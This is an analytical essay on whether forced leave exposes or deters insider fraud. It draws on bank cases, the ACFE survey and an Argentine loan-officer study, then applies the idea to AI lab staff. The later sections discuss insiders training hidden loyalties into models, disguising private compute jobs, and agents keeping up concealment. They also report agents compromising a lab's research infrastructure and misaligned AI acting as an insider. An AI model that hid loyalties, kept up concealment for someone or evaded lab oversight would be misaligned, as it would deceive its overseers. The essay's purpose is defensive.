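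A bank can make enforcement depend less on the manager. The personnel department can set the dates, and the computer system can close the trader's account on the first morning of leave unless someone outside the trading business has approved a waiver. At Société Générale, the head of Delta One would then have had to ask permission to keep Kerviel at work and explain the reason each time. Someone who knew neither Kerviel nor his father might have agreed once, but would have had less reason to keep agreeing. Allfirst could have used the same automatic cut-off to stop Rusnak from trading on holiday.

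This arrangement takes more effort than adding a rule to the staff handbook, and the bank still has to find a competent stand-in. It also depends on senior managers wanting to know what the stand-in finds. At Daiwa Trust, senior managers were hiding the losses themselves, so an automatic rule for traders would not have stopped them.

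## Whether absence uncovers or deters concealment

Iguchi, Kerviel and Rusnak never fully handed over their books for two weeks, so their frauds provide little evidence of what a real absence achieves. In some other cases the employee did go away and the wrongdoing came to light, which suggests that an absence can expose concealment but doesn't show how often it does. Survey figures haven't settled the matter, because employers that require leave differ from others in many ways. The strongest evidence is about deterrence and comes from loan officers in Argentina, who reported more frankly when they expected a colleague to take over their borrowers.

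### Frauds that surfaced while someone was away

Gangadai Rampersaud Azim worked in New York for Habib American Bank, according to Reg Report's *Following $1.6 million theft, FDIC prohibits New York banker* (2022). Her division handled letters of credit, which are a bank's promise that an importer will pay for goods, and related loans. The U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Gangadai Rampersaud Azim*, describes a theft that she had to keep concealing. When a client repaid a loan, she took the money and moved the loan's due date so that it still appeared outstanding. When the new date arrived, she entered a false loan and used the proceeds to pay off the old one.

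In January 2021 she fell ill and took leave. On 21 January the bank debited $80,200 from a client's account for a loan that had come due, and the client replied that it had paid in 2019. The bank then reviewed all its loans of this kind. It found 14 loans worth more than $1 million that had no documents, and five worth about $706,000 whose due dates she appeared to have extended.

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan said in *Bank Employee Arrested For Defrauding Her Employer Of $1.7 Million* that the employee's absence had led to the discovery of the fraud. In March 2022 a judge sentenced her to 24 months in prison and ordered her to repay $1,685,723, according to *Bank Employee Sentenced To 24 Months For Defrauding Her Employer*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

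The case closely fits the argument for leave. Had she been at work, she could presumably have moved the due date again before the debit, or dealt with the client's query herself. The dates also suggest that one week of leave might have been too short. Someone using her password entered the last false loan on 12 January. If she had gone on leave the next morning for five banking days, her leave would have ended on 20 January, the day before the debit.

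But the scheme had already lasted about twelve years. The FDIC and New York's regulator had recommended two weeks' leave since the 1990s, but the complaint contains nothing about the bank's leave policy or her earlier holidays. If she did take long holidays, they didn't expose the scheme. Another employee may have helped her conceal it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two exchanged emails about the scheme, and the other employee seems to have verified one of the improper wire transfers. Each of the roughly 200 transfers was for less than $10,000, so only one person had to verify it.

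Alexis Stenfors, a senior trader at Merrill Lynch in London, was on holiday in February 2009 when he learned that his managers were asking about the value of his positions. He contacted them and admitted overvaluing the positions, according to a Reuters report in The Royal Gazette. City AM's *Merrill trader is struck off by the FSA* reported that he had first called it a "misunderstanding". The regulator's statement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK's FSA Bans Trader For 'Mis-Marking'* (2010), put the overvaluation at around $100 million over one month and the bank's resulting write-down at $456 million. The FSA banned him from the industry but was prepared to consider lifting the ban after five years.

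This gives defenders of leave some support, because no counterparty will write in to dispute a false valuation. But the managers might have asked the same questions if he had been at his desk, since banks had good reason to worry about valuations in early 2009. He was also in touch with the office and, according to the reports, he confessed rather than being found out by a stand-in. Under a strict ban on contact, Merrill would have had to work out the true values without him.

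The third case is weaker. In September 2019 Mitsubishi accused an oil trader at Petro-Diamond, its Singapore subsidiary, of losing about $320 million. According to the Daily Mirror (2019), Mitsubishi said that he had disguised unauthorised trades as hedges since January, that falling oil prices had caused large losses from July, and that the subsidiary had begun investigating his work in mid-August. Super Punch's *Mitsubishi says Singapore-based oil trader lost $320 million in unauthorized trades* (2019) quotes a Reuters report in which a spokesman said the company found the losses while trying to locate the trader, who had not returned from a holiday.

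The trader denied making any unauthorised trades. His lawyer said that he had followed his managers' orders and that the company had caused the losses by closing the positions too early, according to Bloomberg's *Oil Trader Fired by Mitsubishi Denies Allegation of Hidden Bets*.

Even on Mitsubishi's account, the loss might have been discovered without the holiday. Someone who expects his employer to discover a huge loss within days has a reason not to return, so the approaching discovery may have caused the absence rather than resulted from it.

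### What such cases cannot show

Some frauds will surface during an absence by coincidence. An employee who is away for five weeks a year, through holidays and illness, is absent about a tenth of the time. If absence had no effect on detection, about a tenth of frauds would still come to light while the culprit was away, or about 230 cases in a collection of 2,400.

People also retell the cases in which an absence exposed a fraud. At Azim's arrest the chief prosecutor remarked that she now faced "a much longer absence from work", and within three months Zavoina was using the case to teach Oklahoma's bankers. Holidays during which a stand-in noticed nothing are less likely to be written up. Zavoina's article also describes a teller in Arkansas who took $285,125 over about 12 years, a stack of $100 bills at a time. It doesn't mention her holidays, but if she took any in the early years, they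 evidently did not expose her.

To estimate the chance that a single leave exposes a fraud, one needs to know how many leaves the fraud survived. The newspaper story about Azim doesn't establish this number. If she took a long holiday in each of the twelve years before her illness, her record would be one exposure in thirteen absences, or about 8 per cent. If the illness was her first long absence since 2008, her record would be one exposure in one absence.

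### The fraud examiners' survey

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members every two years about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners in 143 countries and territories. Investigators worked on these cases between January 2024 and September 2025 and reported which of 18 anti-fraud controls the victim had at the time of the fraud. ACFE then compared losses with and without each control. It treats job rotation and mandatory vacation as one control, which was present in 27 per cent of cases.

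| Control | Share of cases | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 months | 16 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 months | 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
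| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 months | 12 months |

Defrauded employers that had job rotation or mandatory vacation lost about half as much as those without, and the fraud ended four months sooner. These differences would be expected if mandatory leave worked, but they could also appear if it had no effect.

The figures for codes of conduct are the best reason to doubt that rotation or vacation alone explains the lower losses. A code of conduct does not open anyone's post or check anyone's trades, yet losses were 50 per cent lower where an employer had one, compared with 49 per cent for rotation or vacation. The difference in duration was a third in both cases. Losses were lower with all 18 controls, by 37 per cent on average. It is hard to believe that each control had such a large effect of its own. More likely, well-run organisations tend to have many controls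 at once, so the difference measured for each control partly reflects the effects of the others.

An invented example shows how large this error could be. Suppose that surprise audits halve the average loss from $150,000 to $75,000 and leave has no effect. Suppose also that 80 per cent of employers with a leave rule run surprise audits, but only 30 per cent of other employers do. The average loss will be $90,000 at employers with a leave rule and $127,500 at the rest, so leave will appear to cut losses by 29 per cent.

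Organisations that have one control seem to have others as well. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 32 per cent had rotation or mandatory vacation, compared with 8 per cent of smaller ones. The larger organisations were also more than three times as likely to have surprise audits and data monitoring. Size alone would not explain the lower losses, because the median loss was almost the same at the smallest organisations ($126,000) as at the largest ($123,000).

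The kind of employer may matter more. Banks and other financial firms accounted for 439 of the cases, and their median fraud lasted 8 months, the same as at employers with job rotation or mandatory vacation. Supervisors have urged banks to require leave for decades, so banks probably make up a large share of the employers that have it. Junior staff made up 59 per cent of culprits in finance, compared with 41 per cent overall, and they tend to steal less and get caught sooner. Part of the apparent effect of leave may therefore come from differences in the kind of employer and the seniority of the culprit.

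The survey also combines rotation with vacation, so a shop that moves its cashiers around each month counts the same as a bank that locks traders out for ten days. An employer that doesn't enforce its vacation rule may also count the same as one that does. If many of the rules were not enforced, the survey would understate the effect of enforced leave, so not all of its flaws bias the results in favour of mandatory leave.

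The survey can't show whether leave rules deter fraud, because it includes only discovered frauds. If a leave rule stopped every small theft but had no effect on large ones, the median loss among the remaining cases would rise, and the rule would look harmful even though it had prevented crime. To measure deterrence, ACFE would also need data on employers that had leave rules and no fraud.

The survey also cannot show how many frauds an absence exposed. ACFE asks how each fraud first came to light, and its categories include tips, audits, confessions and accidents, but not absences. Azim's case would presumably count as a tip from a customer. Tips accounted for 43 per cent of cases, and about a fifth of those tips came from customers. Some of those customers may have spoken up when they did because their usual contact wasn't there to reassure them.

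Other answers in the survey are relevant to the argument that a fraudster must be present to keep a fraud hidden. Only 11 per cent of the frauds involved no concealment. But the most common method, used in 39 per cent of cases, was creating false paper documents, and a forged invoice can sit in a file for years without needing attention. False transactions in the accounting system, which are closer to a trader's fictitious trades, appeared in 19 per cent. Nearly half of the frauds involved two or more people, so one person might often have kept the fraud hidden while another was away.

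Another reason for caution is that medians in this survey can halve between editions for reasons unrelated to any control. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) covered 1,921 cases with a median loss of $145,000. Two years later the median was $104,000, a fall of 28 per cent, although the typical fraud still lasted 12 months. ACFE links the higher losses of recent years to the pandemic. Some categories changed much more. The median theft of cash on hand fell from $50,000 to $20,000, and it seems unlikely that employers became so much better at guarding their cash in two years. These categories contain only a couple of hundred cases each, compared with about 650 for rotation or vacation, so chance affects them more.

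### Loan officers who expected a successor

To test whether the prospect of a handover changes behaviour, researchers need people who face it at different times for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini found such people at a large multinational bank in Argentina (*Information and incentives inside the firm*, 2010). Their 2008 working draft, which has the same title, gives the method and numbers in detail.

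The study covered 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and gave it a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5 (worst). Ratings of 4 and 5 were automatic once a firm had defaulted, but the officer chose among 1, 2 and 3. An officer who downgraded a firm was often admitting that her own lending had gone badly.

The bank recommended that no officer keep the same borrowing firm for more than three years. The chance of a handover in any month was below 5 per cent for the first two and a half years, then rose above 15 per cent in the three months before the three-year mark. Fifty-eight per cent of the officer-firm pairings that reached month 34 ended within the next three months. The timing of a handover under the rule depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, not on the firm's troubles or suspicion of the officer.

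A firm's rating might still have changed at the three-year mark because its business had changed. To rule this out, Hertzberg and colleagues used a public register that listed every Argentine bank's rating of every borrower. If a firm was in trouble, other banks should have lowered its rating too. The researchers then measured how well the officer's rating predicted default over the next twelve months, beyond what the other banks' ratings predicted.

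At the end of the second year, firms that officers rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms they rated 1. By the end of the third year, with a handover imminent, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The ratings had also become more pessimistic on average, by 12 per cent of a standard deviation, so officers were mostly disclosing bad news that they had previously left out.

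The officers who ended up keeping their borrowers had improved the accuracy of their ratings as much as those who moved, so expecting a successor was enough to produce the improvement. The bank also had a second rating, which a computer calculated from accounts, collateral and repayment records, and its accuracy did not change as the third year ended. If officers had simply begun to work harder at collecting information, the computer's rating should have improved too. They seem to have already known about the problems and not reported them.

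Their careers explain why. When an officer downgraded a firm in the third year, the bank later gave her about 15 per cent fewer firms to manage. If her successor downgraded it instead, the damage to her career was two to five times as great, depending on the estimate. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in the first six months, because everyone knew the loan was not hers. An officer who expected to hand over a bad loan was therefore better off reporting it first.

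Hertzberg and colleagues explain this choice with a model in which a good officer makes sounder loans than a poor one and is better at spotting trouble. The following numbers are invented. A good officer's loan turns out well 70 per cent of the time, and a poor officer's 30 per cent. When a loan is bad, a good officer notices 65 per cent of the time and a poor one 35 per cent. The bank initially thinks an officer is equally likely to be good or poor, and the officer wants its opinion of her to be as high as possible. She has just noticed that one of her loans is bad.

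If she reports it, the bank revises the probability that she is good to

(0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 44 per cent.

If no one will ever take over the loan and the bank expects officers to keep quiet, silence leaves her at 50 per cent, so she hides the problem. Now suppose that a successor is coming, who has an even chance of noticing it, and that the bank expects officers to report what they find. If the successor exposes the loan, the bank concludes that she both made a bad loan and failed to notice. The probability that she is good falls to

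(0.3 × 0.35) / (0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.65) = 19 per cent.

If the successor misses it too, the figure rises to 59 per cent. The average of 19 and 59 per cent is 39 per cent, which is less than the 44 per cent she gets by reporting the loan, so she reports it.

Much of this could apply to block leave. A trader who knows that a colleague will value her book in March may correct an optimistic price in February, and the bank would gain even if the colleague found nothing. The Argentine results also suggest that the handover need not be certain to have this effect. Hertzberg and colleagues propose choosing at random whom to rotate, which would cost less than rotating everyone. Leave ordered without notice might work similarly.

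But a stand-in is a weaker threat than a successor, because a successor would eventually get the blame for any problem he failed to report. A stand-in hands the book back after ten working days and may then sit next to its owner for years.

The penalty for confessing also matters. An officer in Argentina who downgraded a firm kept her job and lost some of her portfolio. A trader who admits to hundreds of fictitious trades can expect dismissal and perhaps prison, about the same as if a stand-in finds them. In the invented example, the officer confesses because 44 is better than 39. If confessing left her with zero, she would stay silent. Leave probably does more to discourage flattering valuations and small breaches of limits than to make an established rogue trader confess.

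Senior people may respond least. Officers over 38, the oldest quarter of the group, did not change their ratings as a handover approached, perhaps because the bank had already judged them. The other officers' ratings became more informative before a handover, but less so again after the three-year mark. An annual absence would repeat the pressure more often, but the study covers only one rotation rule and cannot show whether officers would respond to a shorter interval. In India, too, officers who expected a successor took less care over lending that nobody could easily check, so franker reports are not the only effect of a handover.

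### Refusing leave as a warning sign

In the 2026 survey, frauds by people who had refused to take vacations caused a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases. Their median duration was between 18 and 24 months, compared with 12. Part of this pattern would appear even if the refusals were unrelated to the fraud. A three-month fraud may not overlap with any planned holiday, while a two-year fraud gives the culprit several chances to refuse one and colleagues several chances to notice. Losses also grow with time, so a sign that takes time to appear will tend to accompany large losses.

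Refusal to take vacations was also uncommon. ACFE asked about 20 kinds of suspicious behaviour, and refusing vacations was not among the eight most common, each of which appeared in at least 9 per cent of cases. Investigators therefore recorded no refusal in more than nine cases out of ten. Some of those culprits may never have been told to take leave, and others evidently felt able to take a holiday. A bank that relied on refusal to identify wrongdoers would miss most of them if its staff resembled the people in the survey.

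A bank judging a refusal also needs to know how many honest traders refuse leave. In this invented example, 1 trader in 2,000 is concealing something. Half of the concealers refuse leave, as do a tenth of the honest traders, who may have deals to close or nowhere they want to go. Among 20,000 traders, 5 of the 10 concealers and 1,999 of the 19,990 honest traders refuse. Only 5 of the 2,004 refusers, or about 1 in 400, are concealing anything.

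A trader who refuses leave is five times as likely to be concealing something as the average trader, which may justify a quiet review. But only one refuser in 400 is concealing anything, so a manager who treated refusal as a sign of guilt would almost always be wrong. If each review costs $5,000, the bank will spend about $2 million for every concealer among those it reviews. That expense is worthwhile if it prevents a loss on the scale of Kerviel's, but not if the typical loss is $100,000.

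The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a bank enforces leave so well that only 2 per cent of honest traders try to avoid it, and concealers still refuse half the time, about 1 refuser in 80 is concealing something. This supports FINRA's advice to watch people who repeatedly ask for exemptions, since a request is stronger evidence of concealment at a firm that rarely grants them. But if only 8 per cent of concealers refuse, which is about the highest figure consistent with the survey, while a tenth of honest traders do, refusal is slight evidence of innocence. The survey covers many jobs besides trading, and many employers that never pressed anyone to take leave, so 8 per cent is probably too low for traders at a strict bank, though by how much is a guess.

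If a trader refuses to take leave, the best response is to send him anyway. Doing so spares the bank from deciding whether he looks guilty, and an honest trader loses little except his choice of dates.

### A study that would settle the matter

Neither ACFE's survey nor the Argentine study by Hertzberg and colleagues tests mandatory leave directly. ACFE compared employers that differ in many other ways, and Hertzberg and colleagues studied permanent handovers. A direct test would compare staff who had to take leave with similar staff at the same banks who did not have to.

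ACFE could start by adding two questions to its next survey, asking whether the culprit was away when the fraud came to light and how many days the culprit had been absent in the previous year. Suppose that culprits were away for 10 per cent of their working time but that 30 per cent of frauds surfaced during those absences. Discovery would then be nearly four times as likely on a day away as on a day at work. If the share of frauds was also close to 10 per cent, the famous cases would look like coincidence. Sick leave would be the most useful absence to examine, because culprits seldom choose when to fall ill. The Petro-Diamond problem would remain for people who stayed away because they expected to be caught.

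These questions would reveal nothing about deterrence. To measure it, several large banks would have to assign leave by lottery. They should draw lots for whole desks or branches rather than individuals, since colleagues talk and may cover for one another. In the first group, everyone would go on leave for ten working days a year, with no access and an independent stand-in. In the second, staff would take their holidays as they liked. In the third, the bank would announce the same compulsory leave but cancel it at the last moment for half the desks, which would show how much the threat deters concealment without the absence.

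After two years, auditors who did not know which desk was in which group would examine every book and confirm its positions with outsiders. Without this audit, the banks could not tell whether leave had deterred fraud or the checks had missed it. If leave deters concealment, the stand-ins and auditors together should find less of it on the leave desks than ordinary checks and auditors find on the others. If leave uncovers concealment, a larger share of the total found should come to light before the final audit on the leave desks than on the others.

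Rogue trading is so rare that the study would have to be enormous. Suppose that 1 person in 2,000 conceals a serious loss and that leave halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the banks would need about 94,000 people in each group, and more still because people on the same desk behave alike. No group of banks has that many traders, though large retail banks might have enough branch staff.

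A smaller study could count lesser problems, such as overvalued positions, unexplained balances and unreported breaches of limits. If 2 per cent of books contained one and leave halved that share, about 2,300 books in each group would be enough. The result would apply directly only to small concealments, and a bank would have to judge whether people who hide large losses behave the same way. It would still be far better evidence than comparing employers that chose to have a leave rule with those that did not.

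New York would be a convenient place to try it, since its banks may set their own length of leave. A bank that wanted to cut the period from ten days to five could do so for a randomly chosen half of its desks and audit all of them at the end. The trial would measure what the second week adds, which is useful because that week costs banks the most and Azim's dates suggest it may sometimes matter. It would not show whether leave is better than no leave.

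## Whether forced absence could work for AI lab staff

Leading AI labs also have sensitive positions. A few people can access a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are most of what anyone needs to run it. Others control training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, or decide how the company spends its computing budget. Some researchers fear that people in these jobs could use their positions to seize political power.

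Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. Anyone staging a coup has so far needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems that could do those people's work would remove this check. Davidson and his colleagues worried about systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful models. An insider at an AI company could bring about either of the last two. Their proposed remedies included audits for secret loyalties, tighter security inside the labs, and wider access to the most powerful models.

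Labs already watch their staff, mainly because they fear foreign spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, and says that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and closed off parts of its offices. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers then called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

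Turnstiles and access controls keep people away from things they don't need, but they do much less to stop an engineer who needs access for her job from misusing it. Banks invented block leave for employees like her.

### Existing rules and proposals

No AI company appears to require block leave as a check on its staff, and no government or researcher appears to have publicly proposed it for them. Labs publish little about their internal controls, so one of them may have an undisclosed rule.

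OpenAI once gave its employees a compulsory week off. According to Futurism, the company wanted to keep them from leaving while Meta was recruiting its researchers, and many had been working up to 80 hours a week. The break was half the usual length of block leave. It would also have been a poor check on staff, because when most of a company is away in the same week, few people are left to take over their colleagues' work.

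*Why vacation at tech companies should be mandatory* (Slack, 2016) described a rule at Sourcegraph, a software company that makes tools for understanding computer code. Everyone had to spend at least two weeks a year without access to work email, servers or code. Slack cited the FDIC's advice to banks and argued that enforced leave would probably have exposed Kerviel.

But Slack wanted Sourcegraph's rule to encourage code that others could maintain and to let people take holidays without feeling guilty, not to catch wrongdoers. He argued that programmers tend to assume they will always be around to fix their own work, and that they have a reason to keep it simple if they know colleagues will soon have to fix it without their help. He gave no figures for either benefit.

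The rule exempted critical emails with customers, advisers and investors, although Slack wrote that there were no exceptions. Most employees had no such emails to send, so the exemption would have mattered mainly to senior people. Banks also find it hardest to enforce absence among senior staff.

New York's guidance on leave already covers computer staff at banks. The Federal Reserve doesn't name them, but its description of sensitive positions is broad enough to include many of them. An administrator who decides which jobs run on a lab's chips has a similar position. Neither regulator supervises AI labs or had them in mind when writing its guidance.

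### Which wrongs an absence would expose

Mandatory leave exposes bank fraud when the fraudster has to keep working to hide it and someone else has a record that contradicts him. The table applies both conditions to four things an insider at an AI lab might do. No published study appears to have made this comparison, so the ratings are inferences from what happens at banks.

| Wrong | Continuing work needed | Record the insider doesn't control | Fit with leave |
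|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights once | None | Access and network logs | Poor |
| Using computing power privately for months | Restarting jobs and disguising their purpose | Usage logs and bills | Good |
| Training a hidden loyalty into a model | None day to day; perhaps some at each retraining or test | Training data and test results | Weak |
| Withholding bad safety results | Answering questions and keeping later reports consistent | Raw results, or a repeat of the test | Fair |

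**Copying weights**, like copying a customer list, takes no upkeep. Discovering the theft months later would also help a lab less than it would help a bank, which may recover some of its money. RAND, an American research institute, warned in a report on securing model weights that an attacker who obtains them can abuse them almost without restraint. A lab would gain more from requiring two people to approve any transfer of weights than from forced absence.

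Ten days of leave remove one employee's opportunity to copy the weights for about 4 per cent of the working year, but the lab would have to collect the employee's computers as well as close their account. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware.

Forced leave also helps a little against outsiders. If someone logs in as an employee who is supposed to be away, the lab knows at once that something is wrong, and a stolen password is one likely explanation. Leave is less useful against people who apply for jobs under false identities, a danger Anthropic described to investors in a filing that Constantin quotes, because an impostor can keep up the pretence while on leave.

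Mandatory leave is much better suited to exposing **private use of computing power**. Suppose an engineer secretly runs his own project on 200 of a lab's chips, labelled as a routine stability test. The lab's scheduling software ends every job after five working days, so he restarts it each week under a plausible new name. When he goes on leave, the job stops within five working days and nobody restarts it. His stand-in sees that the 200 chips are idle although the team's plan lists them as busy, and that no colleague has complained of a missing result. The stand-in then has at least five more working days to find out what the test was for.

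If the lab let jobs run for a month, the engineer could start one the evening before he left and return before it ended. To notice it, the stand-in would have to ask about jobs that were running normally, so a sensible rule would require him to account for every job on the absent engineer's list.

This wrongdoing also resembles one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues described. A small group that wanted private use of a lab's strongest model would need chips for as long as it ran the model.

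A hidden loyalty is a tendency, trained into a model, to serve one person's interests without other users knowing. Once it is in the weights, nobody has to maintain it, so every copy of the model will still have it if the person who put it there takes two weeks off or resigns.

However, labs keep retraining, testing and replacing their models. An insider who has given a model a hidden loyalty might therefore have to interfere with the next model's training data or explain away a strange test result. If he is on leave during the training run, the new model may lack the loyalty. The lab is then safer, but it has discovered nothing, and he can try again later. If he is on leave when a tester asks about a strange result, somebody else has to look into it and may discover the loyalty.

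Such questions may be rare. Suppose one arises every 60 working days and takes a day to reach someone who will act on it. A ten-day leave on random dates would then have a 9 in 60 chance, or 15 per cent, of catching it. With one leave a year, exposure would take about six years on average. A lab could improve the odds by sending people away while testers are examining a new model. But even 15 per cent may be an overestimate, because the stand-in might accept an innocent explanation for a strange result. Testing models directly for secret loyalties, as Davidson and colleagues suggested, seems a better use of the effort.

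**Withholding bad safety results** is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher tests how often a new model deceives its users, gets a worrying answer and reports a milder one. The raw results are still on the company's servers. If the researcher is on leave when the next version arrives, a stand-in who runs the same test may get numbers that don't fit the earlier report. The researcher could have explained the mismatch by saying that the test settings had changed, but the stand-in has to compare the settings to find out.

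The prospect of a stand-in may help more than anything the stand-in finds. Loan officers in Argentina disclosed bad news before a successor could discover it. A safety researcher could do this more easily than a rogue trader, because she can correct an optimistic report before her leave and call it a fresh analysis, while a trader can't describe a fictitious trade that way.

This only works if the company wants to know about problems. If a researcher played down a result because her managers preferred it that way, reporting it to them would achieve as little as it would have at Daiwa Trust. The stand-in may also worry about his job. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). The company cited a "breach of trust".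 Even if OpenAI was right, an employee who found an awkward result in a colleague's files might well hesitate to report it.

Even people who have left an AI lab have not always been free to criticise it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, recount how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign very broad promises not to criticise it, or lose equity they had already earned. When this became public in 2024, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A stand-in therefore needs a way to report outside the research management, and written protection for doing so.

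### Agents that keep working

A researcher's work can continue while she is on forced leave. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, now do a good deal of the research at some labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post summarised in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), reports that in October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At the busiest point of the day, more than two-thirds of researchers typically had at least four agents running at once.

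If a researcher's agents kept running at the average rate through ten working days of leave, they would do 57 workdays of work under her name. An agent could restart an expired job or send a routine answer to a colleague's question. Kerviel's assistant passed on his explanations unchanged, and an agent could do the same for an absent researcher without any sign that something was wrong.

It is uncertain how far an insider could rely on this. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, all without human intervention. Researchers changed what they delegated over the period, so better agents may explain only part of the improvement.

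Agents do better at watching over work already under way. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported a 79 per cent success rate on that kind of task. If keeping something hidden required one such task a day, and each day's chance of success was independent, an agent with that success rate would get through ten days without a failure only 9 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it would do so 60 per cent of the time. The real chances could be higher, because an agent can often try again after a failure, and success rates have been rising quickly. A lab that based its leave rule on agents needing constant supervision would soon have to rewrite it.

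The safer course is to suspend the agents along with the person, just as banks tell colleagues not to carry out an absentee's instructions. Closing the person's account may not be enough. OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) counts both the agents that researchers start and the agents that those agents start. An agent started by another agent may keep running after the researcher's login stops working if it has its own credentials. The lab would need a record that traces every agent and scheduled job back to a person.

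Some of that work will be urgent, and the stand-in can restart it under his own account after reading the instructions. Having them in writing gives him an advantage over a stand-in at a bank, where a trader may have given his assistant a spoken order that nobody wrote down. A researcher has to give an agent written instructions, so a lab that keeps them has a detailed record of what she asked for. The stand-in may not have time to read months of instructions, but he could read a sample or have another AI system pick out those that don't match any known project.

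Agents also make private use of computing power harder to notice on an ordinary day. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At the recent growth rate estimated in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an extra $500 a day of private use would look like about eight days of normal growth. During leave, the researcher's own use should be zero, so even a small amount on her account would stand out.

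An AI agent might itself be the wrongdoer. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* argues that AI models working inside government agencies will pose the same insider risks as human staff, and that existing insider-risk programmes have not adapted. It recommends evaluating and monitoring the models, not giving them leave. A lab could imitate leave by handing one model's work to another for two weeks and checking what the second model found. The second model should preferably come from a different developer, because models with similar training may have the same fault.

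For now, sending a researcher home would still interrupt an AI lab's work. According to OpenAI's September post, researchers set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system, while high-level planning makes up very little of what agents produce. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. As that share falls, a researcher's absence will interrupt less work, and suspending her agents will become the more important part of the rule.

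### Stand-ins, schedules and exemptions

A lab may have only two or three people who understand a particular part of its training system. If they work 80 hours a week, none of them has time to cover for a colleague. A stand-in who can barely keep the system running won't investigate an odd label on a test.

Agents may make this easier. OpenAI reported in September that agents were good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. Attendance fell during 2026 at several teams' regular sessions for helping researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A stand-in could ask an agent for help with an unfamiliar system instead of phoning the person on leave. The stand-in should use a fresh agent, since one that the absent person had set up might repeat that person's explanations. If *Slack* was right, people who expect to be away will also leave simpler systems behind,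 though this would take a few rounds of leave to show.

Managers will also object that the company can't spare anyone while it races its rivals. Some employees raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Two people told Reuters the company had since begun to change its approach.

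OpenAI has recently accepted larger interruptions than one employee's leave. After finding in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

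This suggests that most of the computing power an absent researcher normally uses would not go to waste. It is weaker evidence that a lab can spare the researcher, because OpenAI's staff worked during the pause, rebuilding the systems and finding other uses for the chips.

A lab could reduce disruption by scheduling leave for quiet periods between training runs. But an insider has the least to hide from day to day in those periods, so leave taken then will tend to reveal the least. Similarly, a trader with something to hide prefers to be away in the middle of the month. A reasonable compromise would be to let the team choose the dates in most years and have someone outside the team choose them in the others.

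The objection about executives is more serious. Davidson and colleagues were especially worried about leaders, who can usually excuse themselves from rules they control. Leaders may not need to log in to anything either, because other people act on their instructions. Companies can restrict quite senior people. At Meta, according to Constantin, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. But a chief executive's approval would have to come from the board, the only body above him.

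If a chief executive had to take leave, the board would have to appoint an acting chief executive for two weeks, with full power to inspect any budget and question anyone. The leave might reveal more than an engineer's would, because a chief executive who wanted a secret project would not need to disguise it with false labels. He could approve the money and tell the staff to discuss it with nobody else. While he was away, they would have to bring their questions to someone who had never heard of the project. The leave would fail to expose it if they telephoned him instead, or if the board owed its seats to him.

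Finally, no regulator appears to be asking AI labs to require leave. Daiwa Trust neglected mandatory leave even though examiners complained about it. A lab with no examiner could drop the rule when work got busy, and outsiders would probably never find out.

Other outsiders could apply some pressure. Insurers already ask American banks about leave, and a company that insures a lab against theft by employees could do the same. A government that buys a lab's models for sensitive work could require the leave in its contract. OpenAI wrote in September that the law should require labs to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Those reports could easily include the share of staff in sensitive roles who took their full leave, and the number of waivers.

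### What a workable rule would contain

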